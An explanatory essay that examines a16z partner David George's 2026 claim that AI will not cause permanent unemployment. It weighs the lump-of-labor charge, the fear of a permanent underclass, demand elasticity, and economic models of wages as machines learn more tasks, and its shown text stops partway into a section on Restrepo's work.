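# Andreessen Horowitz's Claim That the "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Fantasy

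## The essay and the fear it answers

*The “AI Job Apocalypse” Is a Complete Fantasy* (2026) is an essay by David George, a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm also known as a16z. George argues that AI will not cause permanent unemployment across the economy. He says people who expect it to are committing the lump-of-labor fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work, so any work a machine or a newcomer does leaves less for existing workers.

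He was writing against the public mood. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history,’* cites a March 2026 Quinnipiac survey in which 70% of Americans thought AI would reduce job opportunities, up from 56% a year before. Some of the loudest warnings came from the heads of AI companies.

The firm's website dates the essay Wednesday, 6 May 2026, but Lichtenberg, who covered it for Fortune the next day, placed it on Tuesday. He also treated it as a statement by the firm, and George does write "we" for most of it. According to the disclaimer under the text, though, posts give the views of the individual staff member, not those of a16z. So the argument is George's own, although both of the firm's founders have publicly made versions of it.

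### The "permanent underclass"

George first criticizes the idea of a "permanent underclass", a feared group of people whose labor AI has made nearly worthless and who own too little capital to recover. The phrase had circulated in the AI and start-up world of the San Francisco Bay Area for about a year before the journalist Jasmine Sun brought it to a general readership in a New York Times guest essay on 30 April 2026, six days before George's essay. *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?* (Sun, 2026) describes a theory that people have limited time to build wealth before AI and robots can fully replace human labor. In this theory, everyone then stays in the class they are in. Owners of capital grow richer by putting machines to work, while everyone else has nothing to sell and lives on welfare.

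The word "underclass" is older and, by Sun's account, became common in the United States in the 1960s as a name for the factory workers whom the postwar automation boom had left behind. Those workers lost out during a boom, so strong national totals don't rule out losses for particular groups of workers.

How many people sincerely believe the theory is unclear. In *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass?*, a June 2026 interview with the political scientist Rory Truex, Sun called it in many ways a meme and a hyperbole, and doubted that most people in Silicon Valley sincerely believe it. Nearly everywhere in the industry, she found a milder expectation that AI will by default widen inequality and make it harder to move up. Her Times essay also notes that most economists and AI experts do not expect the extreme scenario. The phrase was still circulating in December 2026, when the Chinese commentary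 account 格隆 (2026) published *硅谷流传出一个恐怖概念*. It disputed the idea that the rich will be spared, arguing that AI also weakens the control over information and distribution from which today's elites profit.

The best-known forecast behind the fear comes from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He gave an interview to the news site Axios in May 2025, and according to its *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he thought AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20% within one to five years. The unemployment rate counts jobless people only if they are looking for work, so it understates the damage if displaced workers give up. Axios also described how the losses might happen. Companies would stop opening new positions, stop refilling the ones people leave, and then replace existing staff with AI agents, which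 are programs that carry out work on their own.

Amodei's figure describes a temporary spike in unemployment. He did not predict that the rate would stay that high, but he did worry about lasting harm. He told Axios that if a large part of the population could no longer contribute economically, ordinary people would lose the leverage that democracy depends on. In a January 2026 essay, which Sun quotes, he wrote about an "unemployed or very-low-wage" underclass that would begin with people of lower intellectual ability and spread to more of the population as AI improved.

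Amodei, the most prominent of those raising the alarm, had changed his tone by the time George published. At a press briefing in New York on 5 May, the day before the essay, he suggested that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will do the remaining 10% and that part will expand to fill their time. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, notes that he added a caveat almost immediately: AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and may strain the economy more than they did. That day, at least, he and George were using the same economic argument, and much of their remaining disagreement was about the speed of change.

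### George's argument and his concessions

George starts from the view that human wants have no fixed limit. He gives the example of the economist John Maynard Keynes, who predicted almost a century ago that automation would bring a 15-hour working week. George writes that machines did free up labor, as Keynes expected, but that people found new productive things to do, which Keynes had not foreseen.

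George then moves from wants to prices. He agrees with his unnamed opponents, whom he calls "doomers", that the price of cognition is collapsing. They infer that human thinking will lose its value, while he infers that people will want far more thinking than before. He appeals to the Jevons paradox, in which making an input cheaper or more efficient to use raises total use of it, because demand grows by more than the saving. The British economist William Stanley Jevons noticed this in the nineteenth century with coal, whose consumption rose as steam engines became more efficient. George allows in a footnote that demand for some goods does run out, since a household with two cars has little use for a third. But he finds it absurd to suppose that demand for cognition has run out when there is so much left to do in robotics, space and biotechnology.

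Tractors, electric motors, spreadsheets and online travel booking all took over work that people had done. George argues that in each case people found jobs elsewhere, often in lines of work nobody had foreseen.

George distinguishes substitution, in which AI does a task in place of a worker, from augmentation, in which AI makes a worker more productive without replacing them. He grants that AI is an existential threat to some jobs, but argues that it makes others more valuable and that augmentation outweighs substitution. He cites estimates by Goldman Sachs and a tally of company earnings calls in which mentions of augmentation outnumber mentions of substitution by about eight to one. His main example is software engineering, where AI multiplies what a programmer can produce, yet the number of jobs has risen since the beginning of 2025. He adds that it is probably too soon to tell whether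 AI is the reason.

The distinction between augmentation and substitution is less clear than that tally suggests. In *notes on AI, labor, and China*, published in her newsletter jasmi.news a week after George's essay, Sun returned to the subject and imagined a design firm that buys an image generator. The senior designer uses it to try out more ideas for a brand. The junior designer, who used to illustrate the company blog, is no longer needed, because the editors can prompt the tool themselves. In her other example, a fast-growing start-up gets a coding tool and keeps hiring engineers, while a declining software company gets the same tool and cuts half its engineers. If she is right, whether AI augments or replaces workers depends more on the firm's circumstances than on the technology, and what executives tell investors on earnings calls is weak evidence about which will prevail.

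George turns last to employment data up to the spring of 2026. Much of this research scores occupations by AI exposure, meaning how much of their work AI could do or how much of it people already use AI for. He reads the studies as showing no net change in employment and some reshuffling between jobs and tasks. He acknowledges one exception, which is that researchers at Stanford, the Dallas Fed and the Census Bureau found that entry-level jobs with high exposure have become harder to find. He replies that the same researchers variously saw entry-level jobs increase where AI augments workers.

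George goes further than "no change" at one point and calls AI a net creator of jobs so far. He is referring largely to jobs in the skilled trades that build data centers. These jobs come from building AI capacity, not from using it, so they are weak evidence of what happens once offices adopt the technology. George partly concedes this when he sets the longer-term effects aside and calls AI a jobmaker "for now".

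He also concedes that AI will eliminate some tasks and shrink some roles, naming customer service representatives and medical transcriptionists, two occupations that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics already expects to decline. He expects "painful transitions" and says productivity gains may take time to spread through the economy. He asks for sympathy and effort to smooth the changes, including job retraining, which he says a16z is proud to support. In a footnote, he adds that expectations about AI's future effect on employment lean toward losses, though most are still of no effect.

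So the essay denies only "economy-wide, permanent unemployment". A wave of white-collar layoffs followed by ten years of slow recovery would not contradict George. It would still be serious for the people laid off, and Sun quotes the economist Carl Benedikt Frey as saying that "the short run can be a lifetime."

### Joblessness and the underclass are different fears

George opens with the permanent underclass but then argues mostly against permanent unemployment, as if refuting one refuted the other. A country could have an underclass even with nearly everyone employed, if competition from machines pushed most people's wages very low and the gains went to the machines' owners. Economists track this division with the labor share, the part of national income that workers receive as wages and benefits; the rest goes mainly to owners of capital. The labor share can fall while unemployment stays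 low. Amodei's wording in January covered both the unemployed and the very badly paid.

George's one direct reply on inequality is that people who become fantastically wealthy will need to spend their money somewhere, and their spending will create whole new service industries, as he says it did before, with median wages rising along the way. He also mentions that travel agents' pay caught up with the rest of the private sector, but this covers only those who kept their jobs.

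Sun, who answers George by name in her newsletter, doubts that a small rich class can buy as much as a large middle class. The rich have the same 24 hours in a day as everyone else, so after hiring a few personal trainers and life coaches, they will save or invest the rest of their money. She also argues that even if demand for a product rises, as the Jevons paradox predicts, firms have no need to hire people if machines can meet that demand.

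Neither objection shows that an underclass is coming, and Sun does not claim to know, but both reveal gaps in the essay. George discusses at length whether people will find work, but says much less about what the work will pay and nothing about who will own the machines. Yet lack of ownership is what makes the feared underclass permanent, because workers whose wages collapse can recover only if they have capital, such as shares in the companies that profit.

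### Earlier versions from the same firm

George says in a footnote that Marc Andreessen, who founded the firm with Ben Horowitz, had written about this before and that it was time for a refresh. Andreessen (2014) was already posting about robots and jobs in June of that year. His March 2023 post, *Why AI Won't Cause Unemployment*, looks like a direct precursor of George's. In it he mocked a "jobs apocalypse" that is always right around the corner, and recalled the panics over outsourcing in the 2000s and over robots in the 2010s. But he then set the standard economic arguments aside for another. Mollman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen*, reported his claim that AI is "already illegal across most of the economy" because regulation keeps new technology out of it. Andreessen thought workers were safe because AI could not reach their industries, which is nearly the reverse of George's case, where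 AI has to spread so that prices fall and demand grows.

The lump-of-labor argument was central to *Why AI Will Save the World*, which Andreessen published on the a16z website in June 2023. He listed the fear that AI will take all our jobs and the fear of "crippling inequality" as separate claims, a distinction that George's essay blurs.

Andreessen returned to the subject on a podcast in March 2026, calling the idea of labor displacement "100% incorrect" (Angelo, 2026, *Marc Andreessen says AI layoffs are a farce*). He said the lump-of-labor belief had always been wrong and would be wrong again. He blamed recent layoffs on overhiring after the pandemic. He estimated that large companies were overstaffed by at least 25%, and many by 50 or 75%, and said AI gave them an excuse to cut jobs. He argued that AI could not be the real cause because, until December 2025, it was not good enough to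 do those jobs.

That last claim weakens George's use of employment data. If AI could not do these jobs before December 2025, both sides should expect it to have displaced few workers by the spring of 2026, because the data cover only a few months of the technology that the argument is about.

Horowitz has relied more on history. Earlier in 2026, according to Lichtenberg, he said on another podcast that AI had been advancing since at least 2012, when it transformed computer vision, without the catastrophic job losses that people predicted. In a video from a Utah conference, covered in Lichtenberg's *A16z's Ben Horowitz sees 'AI anxiety' consuming Silicon Valley founders* (2026), he recalled that more than 90% of Americans were once farmers and said AI would very likely make things far better for everybody. He also raised a problem with complete automation by asking, if companies have no people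 in them, "who's going to buy your software?" He thought disruption had always been subtler than that and would take time, but his question is close to Sun's worry about who will do the spending.

### The firm's stake in the answer

By Lichtenberg's account, Andreessen Horowitz has invested billions of dollars in AI, from companies that build the underlying models to start-ups that want to use them to disrupt older industries. If the public sees AI as a job-killer, that is bad for those investments because it adds to the pressure for regulation, slows adoption by businesses and puts off consumers. In the disclaimer under George's essay, a16z also states that some of the information in its posts comes from third parties, including companies in its portfolio, and that it has not independently verified this information.

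This interest gives George a motive, but he could still be right. Who raises the question does not affect whether demand for cognition has a limit or whether employment has fallen in the most exposed occupations. Lichtenberg agrees, noting that the historical record and the papers George cites are real.

Interests are also a poor guide to who believes what in this debate, because anyone looking for a motive can find one for every position. In April 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, published a map of the debate that places Andreessen among "the excited". It lists Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft among "the alarmed", though all three sell AI. Critics accused Amodei of hyping his product when he made his forecast in 2025. He softened it in 2026, just as Anthropic began to court public investors, and Sun took that timing as a sign that he had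 meant the original warning.

George's stake is a reason to look closely at which studies he quotes and how well his charts support his claims. It is also a reason to ask what happens if he is wrong, which he doesn't address. Lichtenberg writes that workers will find new roles, as they always have, if the optimists are right. But if governments rely on the optimists and they turn out to be wrong, millions of displaced workers will turn to a safety net and a retraining system that weren't designed for so many people.

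## What the lump-of-labor fallacy is and whether the fear commits it

Economists have made George's charge against very different opponents. David Schloss, who studied wages in British industry, first made it in 1891, in an article on why workmen disliked piece-work (pay by the item instead of by the hour). Many of them thought that a man who worked as fast as he could was taking work from somebody else. One dockyard worker who made washers said that piece-work had roughly doubled his output and that he knew he was doing wrong. Schloss blamed "the theory of the Lump of Labour", the belief that there is only so much work to do and that workers should spread it thinly so everyone gets some.

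The phrase came from workers. In his critical history of the idea, *The "Lump-of-Labor" Case Against Work-Sharing*, Tom Walker found that Schloss had earlier used "the lump of labour" simply as working-class slang. *As Common as Ditchwater*, a post on the economics blog Angry Bear, traces "lump o' labour" to an 1843 novel.

Schloss sympathized with the campaign for an eight-hour day and said his theory had nothing to do with the length of the working day. But the fallacy became the standard reply to people who wanted shorter hours to share out jobs. According to Walker, this reply grew out of an 1894 book by John Rae, who supported the eight-hour day but denied that it would cure unemployment, mainly because rested workers would do as much in less time. Employers' associations and newspapers took up his conclusion, and textbooks later taught first-year students to refute the fallacy. Economists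 have since accused people who fear that immigrants or machines will take jobs of the same fallacy. Paul Krugman applied it to both fears in 2024.

### Does anyone hold the belief?

Walker's main complaint is that people who allege the fallacy never show that those they criticize believe in a fixed amount of work. He gives the example of a 1996 study of work-sharing in Germany, which attributes the idea to "a wide-spread popular belief" and cites nobody who holds it. He also found three dictionaries of economics that define the fallacy the same way but disagree about what is wrong with it.

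Supporters of shorter hours could make a better argument. In 1909 the economist Sydney Chapman argued that tired workers produce less per hour, so a shorter day can raise hourly output. Using a later estimate of this effect, Walker calculated that cutting the full-time week from 42 hours to 37.8 would raise hourly productivity by 4.9%, and that employers would need 5.9% more full-time workers to produce the same total output. Walker held output fixed, as critics accuse work-sharers of doing, but only as a first step. He expected lower unit costs to increase sales and create more jobs.

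Walker (2007), in *Why economists dislike a lump of labor*, concluded that the charge may have obstructed useful discussion of working time. The charge still had appeal in the following decade. Blogging as Sandwichman (2018), Walker quoted a 2017 paper that calls economists "active militants" against the concept. Another post on Angry Bear quotes an International Monetary Fund study that made Walker's point about missing evidence, but faults it for misreading European early retirement. According to the post, those schemes were meant mainly to spare younger workers from layoffs, and less to open up jobs for them.

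Walker was writing about working hours, and George's use of the phrase is closer to the original. Schloss himself explained the fallacy by comparing it to the popular objection to machinery. He wrote that no clear thinker would give up steam ploughs to make work for the unemployed.

Still, Walker's question about who holds the belief applies to George too. George quotes no opponent and writes the "doomer" lines himself. In the first, AI can do our thinking for us, so humanity's "moat" evaporates. This claim is about people losing their advantage over machines, and it would make sense even if the amount of work were growing. George himself adds the assumption that the amount of work is fixed in the next sentence, when he remarks that we have apparently done all the thinking we will ever need or want.

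### How a lower price can create work

George argues that the amount of work is not fixed. When a powerful input gets cheaper, he writes, quality and speed improve, new products become viable, and demand grows, including in other industries. When food gets cheaper, for example, people spend more on housing, health, education, travel and pets.

A labor-saving technology can raise or lower the number of workers in an industry, depending on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. Imagine an industry with 100 workers, each of whom earns $100,000 and makes one unit a year. Labor is the only cost, so each unit sells for $100,000. AI then halves the labor needed for each unit, and competition halves the price. If the elasticity is *e*, the number of units sold grows by a factor of 2^*e*. Since each unit now takes half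 the labor, the number of workers changes by a factor of 0.5 × 2^*e*.

| Elasticity | Units sold | Workers | Customers' spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 100 | $10 million |
| 1.5 | 283 | 141 | $14.1 million |
| 1 | 200 | 100 | $10 million |
| 0.5 | 141 | 71 | $7.1 million |

At an elasticity of 1.5, the industry employs 41% more people even though each unit takes half as much labor. This is the Jevons paradox applied to labor. At an elasticity of 1, employment stays the same, and at 0.5 the industry loses 29% of its jobs. The example favors George's argument, because labor is rarely the only cost. If wages made up half the original price, halving the labor would cut the price by only a quarter, and the elasticity would have to be about 2.4 just to keep all 100 workers.

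The exceptions in George's footnote, such as a household's third car, are goods with very low elasticity. He is probably right that demand for cognition is nowhere near its limit, but that does not show its elasticity is above 1. People can always want more of something and still buy only 41% more of it when the price halves.

How much demand for cognition grows as its price falls also depends on what the thinking is for. A household files one tax return a year however cheap tax advice gets, while a drug company might run a thousand times as many analyses if each cost a hundredth as much. George doesn't estimate this elasticity for either kind of work or for cognition as a whole.

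His argument depends less on elastic demand than his appeal to Jevons suggests, because customers do something with the money they save. At an elasticity of 0.5, their spending on the industry falls from $10 million to $7.1 million, leaving them $2.9 million. If they spend it on things that people make without machines and at the same wage, it pays for 29 jobs, as many as the industry lost. At an elasticity of 1.5, customers spend $4.1 million more on the industry and that much less on everything else, so 41 jobs move in from elsewhere. As long as total spending and wages stay the same and all the money ends up as wages, elasticity affects where people work but not how many of them have jobs.

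The lump-of-labor charge is partly right, because counting only the 29 lost jobs leaves out the $2.9 million spent on new purchases. But that spending brings back all 29 jobs only because all of it pays for human work. If wages are instead a fifth of the price and the rest pays for machines built by other machines, the $2.9 million supports about 6 jobs, and 23 people are still out of work. The remaining $2.3 million goes to the machines' owners, and its effect on jobs depends on how much human work goes into what they buy.

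Economists usually answer the fear that immigrants take jobs by pointing out that immigrants spend their wages, which creates demand for other people's work. An AI system has no wages to spend, and the income from its work goes to its owner. The same answer therefore works for AI only if owners and customers keep buying goods and services that people produce.

The Jevons paradox leaves this question open too, because, as Sun objected, machines might meet the extra demand. One of George's own examples shows how this could happen. He writes that cheap fossil fuels put whalers and woodchoppers out of business but also gave us plastics. Demand for energy grew enormously, but the whalers' jobs did not come back.

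### More work, but less of it for people

The economist Daniel Susskind developed this objection in his book *A World Without Work*. In an Oxford lecture on the book, Susskind (2020) agreed with much of what George would later write. He said most past fears of automation had proved wrong because people saw machines substituting for workers and overlooked how machines also complemented them.

Susskind described three of those ways. Technology makes people more productive at the tasks they keep, as satellite navigation does for taxi drivers. It also makes the economy bigger, which creates demand for workers elsewhere. Britain's economy is more than 100 times the size it was 300 years ago. Finally, technology changes what the economy produces, so people who leave farms can move to factories and later to offices.

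He then argued that all three help workers only while people are better placed than machines to do the tasks. Satellite navigation makes a taxi driver more valuable until the car can drive itself. As an economy grows and changes, there are more and different tasks to do, but machines may be the better choice for those too. Susskind calls the steady spread of machines into human work "task encroachment". He expects it to strengthen substitution and eventually weaken the complementing effects that used to offset it.

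The fear doesn't require a fixed lump of labor, because human work can shrink even while total work grows. Suppose total work triples while the human share falls from 100% to 20%. People then do 20% of three times as much work, or 60% of what they did before. To prevent any fall, total work would have to grow fivefold at a 20% share and twentyfold at a 5% share. The 40% fall could mean a three-day week for everyone or no job for two workers in five, depending on how people divide the remaining work.

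Susskind recounts that in the early 1980s the economist Wassily Leontief claimed that computers and robots would do to people what cars and tractors had done to horses. People wanted much more transport after the car arrived, but they no longer wanted horses to provide it.

Susskind's statistics are weaker than his logic. British farms produce about five times as much as in 1860 with a tenth of the workers, and British manufacturing produces about 150% more than in 1948 with 60% fewer. But these are single sectors, and George uses American farming to argue the opposite, because the people who left the land found other jobs. Susskind is right about the whole economy only if growth fails to create enough human work almost everywhere at once, and figures from a few sectors cannot show that. He also compares AT&T, which had about 760,000 employees when it was the most valuable American company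 in 1964, with Apple, which had 132,000 in 2018, but the staff of one leading firm is poor evidence of how many jobs a country has.

So Susskind has shown that a shortage of work is possible, because no economic law guarantees enough demand for the tasks left to people. That answers the charge of fallacy, but it does not show that a shortage is coming. A critical review of his book in UnHerd fairly points out that he would have to show that AI has sped up task encroachment beyond anything in earlier history, and the book does not.

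The same review argues that creativity requires consciousness, and that success in games and pattern recognition gives no reason to expect AI to master most other work. That objection is much less convincing now than when the review was published, and George could not use it anyway, because he agrees that AI is getting better and better at what was until recently "the exclusive domain of the human brain".

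In 2020 Susskind expected the complementing effects to outweigh the substituting effects in almost all economies for the next decade or so. *A World Without Work* (Susskind, 2026), a lecture with the same title as the book, still treats a general shortage of work as a possibility further off. He notes that the heads of the large technology companies expect AI to outperform people at every economically useful task within five to ten years, and calls this possible but not inevitable.

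This makes it hard to use current hiring against Susskind. George presents the rise in openings for both software engineers and product managers as a concise example of why the lump-of-labor fallacy is wrong. The rise is evidence against the view that AI would already have cut total demand for these workers, but Susskind would also expect plenty of hiring in 2026.

### Which arguments commit the fallacy

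The mistake is real and easy to make. If AI could do 40% of the work in an occupation, it doesn't follow that 40% of the jobs will disappear, unless customers buy no more of the product when it gets cheaper. Extending such a figure to the whole economy also requires assuming that nobody will spend the savings on anything that takes human labor.

A milder version of this criticism applies to Amodei's forecast of a jump in unemployment. He explains how firms would shed staff but not what customers and owners would do with the money saved. Over one to five years the omission may not matter much, because firms can cut staff faster than new industries can grow. His forecast gave a date for the rise but not for any recovery. Anyone who expects the joblessness to be permanent has to account for how the savings would be used.

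People can also lose work while plenty of jobs exist. Susskind calls this frictional technological unemployment and attributes it to displaced workers lacking the right skills, living in the wrong place, or refusing work that doesn't fit their idea of who they are. He says some American men who lost factory jobs would rather be unemployed than work in fields that mostly employ women, such as nursing. None of this depends on a fixed amount of work, and George accepts some of it when he predicts "painful transitions".

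It is also not a fallacy to predict that one occupation will shrink. The prediction is reasonable wherever AI saves a lot of labor and the elasticity of demand is low, and George makes such predictions himself.

Other people expect permanent joblessness because they think machines will take the new work too. The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) presents this as a proof by induction in *AI is not a normal technology*. The proof starts with some number of jobs. AI will end up with any job it does better than a person, and it can do everything better. The same reasoning applies to any new jobs AI creates, and to any jobs that come after those. In this argument, the number of jobs can grow at every step without helping people at all.

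Most critics would attack the premise that AI can do everything better, as theahura acknowledges. The other premise is also doubtful. Under the principle of comparative advantage, a machine that is better at everything may still be too valuable elsewhere to use for some jobs. But having doubtful premises is a different fault from the lump-of-labor fallacy, which is what George alleges.

His charge therefore holds against people who only count the tasks that AI takes over, but not against Susskind and theahura, who both allow for growing demand. George is wrong that the apocalypse story "only works if you assume human wants and ideas suddenly freeze", because in the example above total work triples and human work still falls by 40%. The charge also doesn't address the fear of a permanent underclass, which is partly a fear of low pay.

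### What people may still do best

George could drop the word "only" and keep most of his optimism. He would have to argue that as AI makes many things cheap, people will spend the savings on things that other people do best. His list of what people buy when food gets cheaper includes health and education, which both still involve a lot of human attention. If customers spent their $2.9 million on nurses and teachers, most of it would still go to wages.

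Susskind's arithmetic is consistent with this. A 20% share of the work would be a disaster for workers if total work tripled, but if it grew tenfold, people would do twice as much as before. Computers now do almost all of the world's arithmetic. This did not cause mass unemployment, because the total amount of arithmetic grew beyond what human clerks could have done and people found other things to do.

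He also provides some of the best evidence for the defense. In his Oxford lecture, he said that jobs requiring a lot of human interaction grew by about 12% as a share of the American workforce between 1980 and 2012. In an interview with Andy Fitch for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* blog, he described diners at fine restaurants who felt cheated when they learned their coffee came from a capsule machine, although people struggle to tell the difference in blind tests. The diners were paying for a barista's craft as well as the coffee. Susskind thought people might feel even more strongly about who teaches their children or stands at their bedside.

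It is much less clear how much of the economy is like this. Accountants often told Susskind that clients came to them for the personal touch, and he replied that clients came to get their taxes done and would switch to anything cheaper that did it well. Even therapy may be less secure than it looks. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, an early program that imitated a psychoanalyst, and after a few questions his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it alone.

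theahura considers the demand for human-made things a rounding error, comparable to the trade in hand-carved souvenirs, and would always choose a good pizza over an authentic one. The comparison is too narrow, because it covers objects and leaves out care and teaching, where the person's attention may be part of what the customer is buying. But neither theahura nor Susskind measures how much people would pay for a human being once a machine could do the job as well for less.

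George does not make this defense himself. He expects AI to free people for "higher-order human work", and the frontiers he names are robotics, space, biotechnology and policy research. Customers in those fields mostly want a result, such as a drug that works, and have little reason to care whether a person or a machine did the thinking. Human work there would therefore be among the most at risk if AI kept improving. His case would be stronger if it relied more on nurses and teachers.

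## Economic models in which machines can do most work

Economists have modeled what happens to pay as machines become able to do more kinds of work. Many of their models start from a framework by Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Pascual Restrepo of Yale, which treats production as a list of tasks, each done by people or machines.

### Automation, productivity and new tasks

A hypothetical economy has ten tasks, each of which earns a tenth of all income. People do six and machines do four, so the labor share is 0.6. Average pay equals the labor share times output per worker, so if output per worker is $100,000 a year, average pay is $60,000.

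A machine then takes over one of the six human tasks. The labor share falls to 0.5, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the displacement effect. If output stayed the same, average pay would fall to $50,000. But firms buy the machine because it saves money, so output rises. Output per worker has to rise by 20%, to $120,000, to keep average pay at $60,000.

The effect on pay depends on how much the machine saves. A machine that does $30 worth of work for $29 adds almost nothing to output per worker, so pay is likely to fall. If it does the same work for $3, it adds far more, and pay may rise. Workers are therefore better off with the larger saving, as long as plenty of other tasks remain for them.

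New tasks push the labor share back up when people do them. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) calls this the reinstatement effect. If people take on an eleventh task as valuable as each of the others, they do six of the eleven tasks and the labor share recovers to about 0.55. Output per worker then needs to rise only 10% to restore the old level of pay.

In the framework, these effects need not balance. Employment grew more slowly in the three decades before Acemoglu and Restrepo's paper, which they attribute to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, and to weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. In their terms, George is betting that AI will bring large productivity gains and many new tasks for people.

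### When machines can learn every task

As Susskind pointed out, new tasks help workers only while people are better at them than machines. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) examines what happens when people lose that advantage. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform every task people can.

They break work into pieces much smaller than a job. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling theories, preparing slides, reading students' faces and grading problem sets. They rank these pieces by complexity, which they would measure by the computing power a machine needs for each one. They assume that the maximum complexity machines can handle rises exponentially.

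They argue that there are no new tasks at this level of detail. Prompt engineering is a new job, but it consists of old activities such as defining a goal, writing a request, reading the result and deciding whether to try again. A machine that had mastered all such activities could do new jobs as soon as they appeared.

If there is no maximum to how complex human tasks can be, some work always remains for people. If there is a maximum, perhaps because the brain's computing capacity is finite, machines eventually reach it and can do every task.

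Pay also depends on how many machines there are. Korinek and Suh assume that tasks complement each other, so a shortage of one holds back the rest. Suppose there are ten machines for every worker, each machine is as productive as a person, and machines can do 80% of the tasks while people do the rest. Each tenth of the tasks then has 1.25 machines if machines do it, but only half a worker if people do. Human work is in short supply, so people earn much more than machines do.

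As machines become able to do more tasks, their labor is spread over more of them, and people crowd into the tasks that are left. When machines can do ten-elevenths of the tasks, or about 91%, the amount of labor per task is the same for machines and people. Beyond that point, some people have to take work that machines can also do, and everyone's pay falls to what a machine earns.

Pay can fall suddenly. When the tasks depend on each other very strongly, pay in this example rises until machines can do about 83% of them, then drops by about 85%. Total output keeps growing, to eleven times its original level.

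More machines help workers in this model. With 100 machines per worker instead of ten, people would stay scarce until machines could do 99% of the tasks. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation, which eventually pushes pay down, and investment in more machines, which pushes it up. They simulate four versions of the race, with dates for AGI based on the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 estimate that it was 5 to 20 years away.

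| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, never all of them | Rises roughly in line with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | Rises slightly, then collapses before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything within 5 years | Collapses after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | A large share quickly, but never the rest | Collapses, then starts to recover around year 9 |

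In the last scenario, pay can collapse even though machines never learn to do every task. Under the paper's parameter values, this happens in the long run if machines take over more than 18% of the remaining human tasks each year. Below 9% a year, faster automation makes pay grow faster. Korinek and Suh chose these values for illustration, so the thresholds are not forecasts, but the speed of automation could determine whether pay rises or falls.

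After full automation, output is proportional to the number of machines plus the number of workers, so it would keep growing with no workers at all. Korinek and Suh write of labor being "dethroned as the most important factor of production".

Korinek and Suh extend their model in two ways that have opposite effects on wages. If AI also automates research, better technology raises both wages and the returns on machines, and wages can grow again after the collapse. But if production needs a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, investment eventually stalls. If a tenth of income goes to such a resource, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. Korinek and Suh expect both effects to matter in reality but do not model them together.

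### Amodei's reasons for expecting a break with the past

Amodei expects machines to learn nearly all cognitive tasks soon. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, calls the arrival of powerful AI a rite of passage for humanity. Ojha's *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI* summarizes Amodei's reasons for thinking AI will be harder on workers than earlier machines were.

He points first to speed. In about two years, AI models went from barely completing a line of code to writing substantial parts of working software, while schools take decades to adapt. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) added in June that models now write most of the code at major AI companies. Besides making adjustment more painful, rapid automation lowers pay in Korinek and Suh's model if it outpaces investment.

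Amodei's second reason is that AI affects cognitive work in all sectors at once, including the new jobs that would normally absorb displaced workers. Ojha calls AI "a general labor substitute". By contrast, tractors changed farming and assembly lines changed factories, so displaced workers could move to unaffected sectors.

His last reason, that AI is getting better at each kind of work, underlies his warning about an underclass sorted by ability. In programming, for example, AI has gone from mediocre to very strong. Korinek and Suh model a similar case, in which workers differ in the most complex task they can do. Workers overtaken by machines are paid what it would cost to use a machine instead, while a shrinking group at the top earns more and more, so average pay could look healthy for a long time.

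The argument from speed can be challenged because the model assumes that firms automate a task as soon as the technology allows it and there are enough machines to make it worthwhile. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues that no milestone in a company's lab will suddenly put everyone out of work, although he takes seriously the possibility that AI will improve itself. If firms adopt AI slowly, investment has more time to keep up. But slow adoption weakens the argument from breadth less, because machines that can do every task could still compete with workers for all of them, even if firms take a long time to install them.

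### What comparative advantage guarantees

A common reply is that people will have useful work even if machines are better at everything, because of comparative advantage. Suppose an hour of compute can produce either 100 legal briefs or 10 hours of care, while a person can produce either one brief or one hour of care in an hour. The machine is 100 times better at briefs but only 10 times better at care, so people should provide the care.

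If ten people write briefs for an hour while one compute-hour goes to care, they produce 10 briefs and 10 hours of care. If they swap tasks, they produce 100 briefs and the same amount of care. People have useful work to do, as the principle implies.

It gives much less assurance about pay. One rented compute-hour provides ten hours of care, so a person can charge at most a tenth of the price of a compute-hour for an hour of care.

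| Price of a compute-hour | Most a person can charge for an hour of care | Price of a legal brief |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $10 | $1 |
| $20 | $2 | 20 cents |
| $2 | 20 cents | 2 cents |

The person's comparative advantage is the same in every row, but in the last row an eight-hour day earns at most $1.60, or 20 cents an hour. The economics blogger Maxwell Tabarrok (2025) reports in *What About The Horses?* that two critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Matthew Barnett, agreed with him that AGI would not make human labor worthless, but thought that labor might pay less than people need to live on. If a minimum-wage law required more than 20 cents an hour, employers would rent the machine instead, and people could lose their jobs permanently.

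Low pay in dollars would not necessarily make the carer poor. An hour of care buys ten legal briefs in every row of the table, and if food and housing became cheaper as fast as compute did, the carer would be no worse off in the last row than in the first. But food, housing and data centers all need land and energy. If demand from machines raised the price of land and energy, the carer might be unable to pay rent, even while able to afford plenty of legal advice.

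### Pay tied to the cost of compute

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) derives a similar ceiling for a whole economy. He assumes that some finite amount of compute can do any kind of work, including physical work through computer-controlled machines, and that the supply of compute grows without limit.

He distinguishes between bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, which doesn't. His suggested examples of bottlenecks are producing energy, advancing science and delivering goods. He thinks hospitality, design, the arts and the work of academic economists are probably supplementary.

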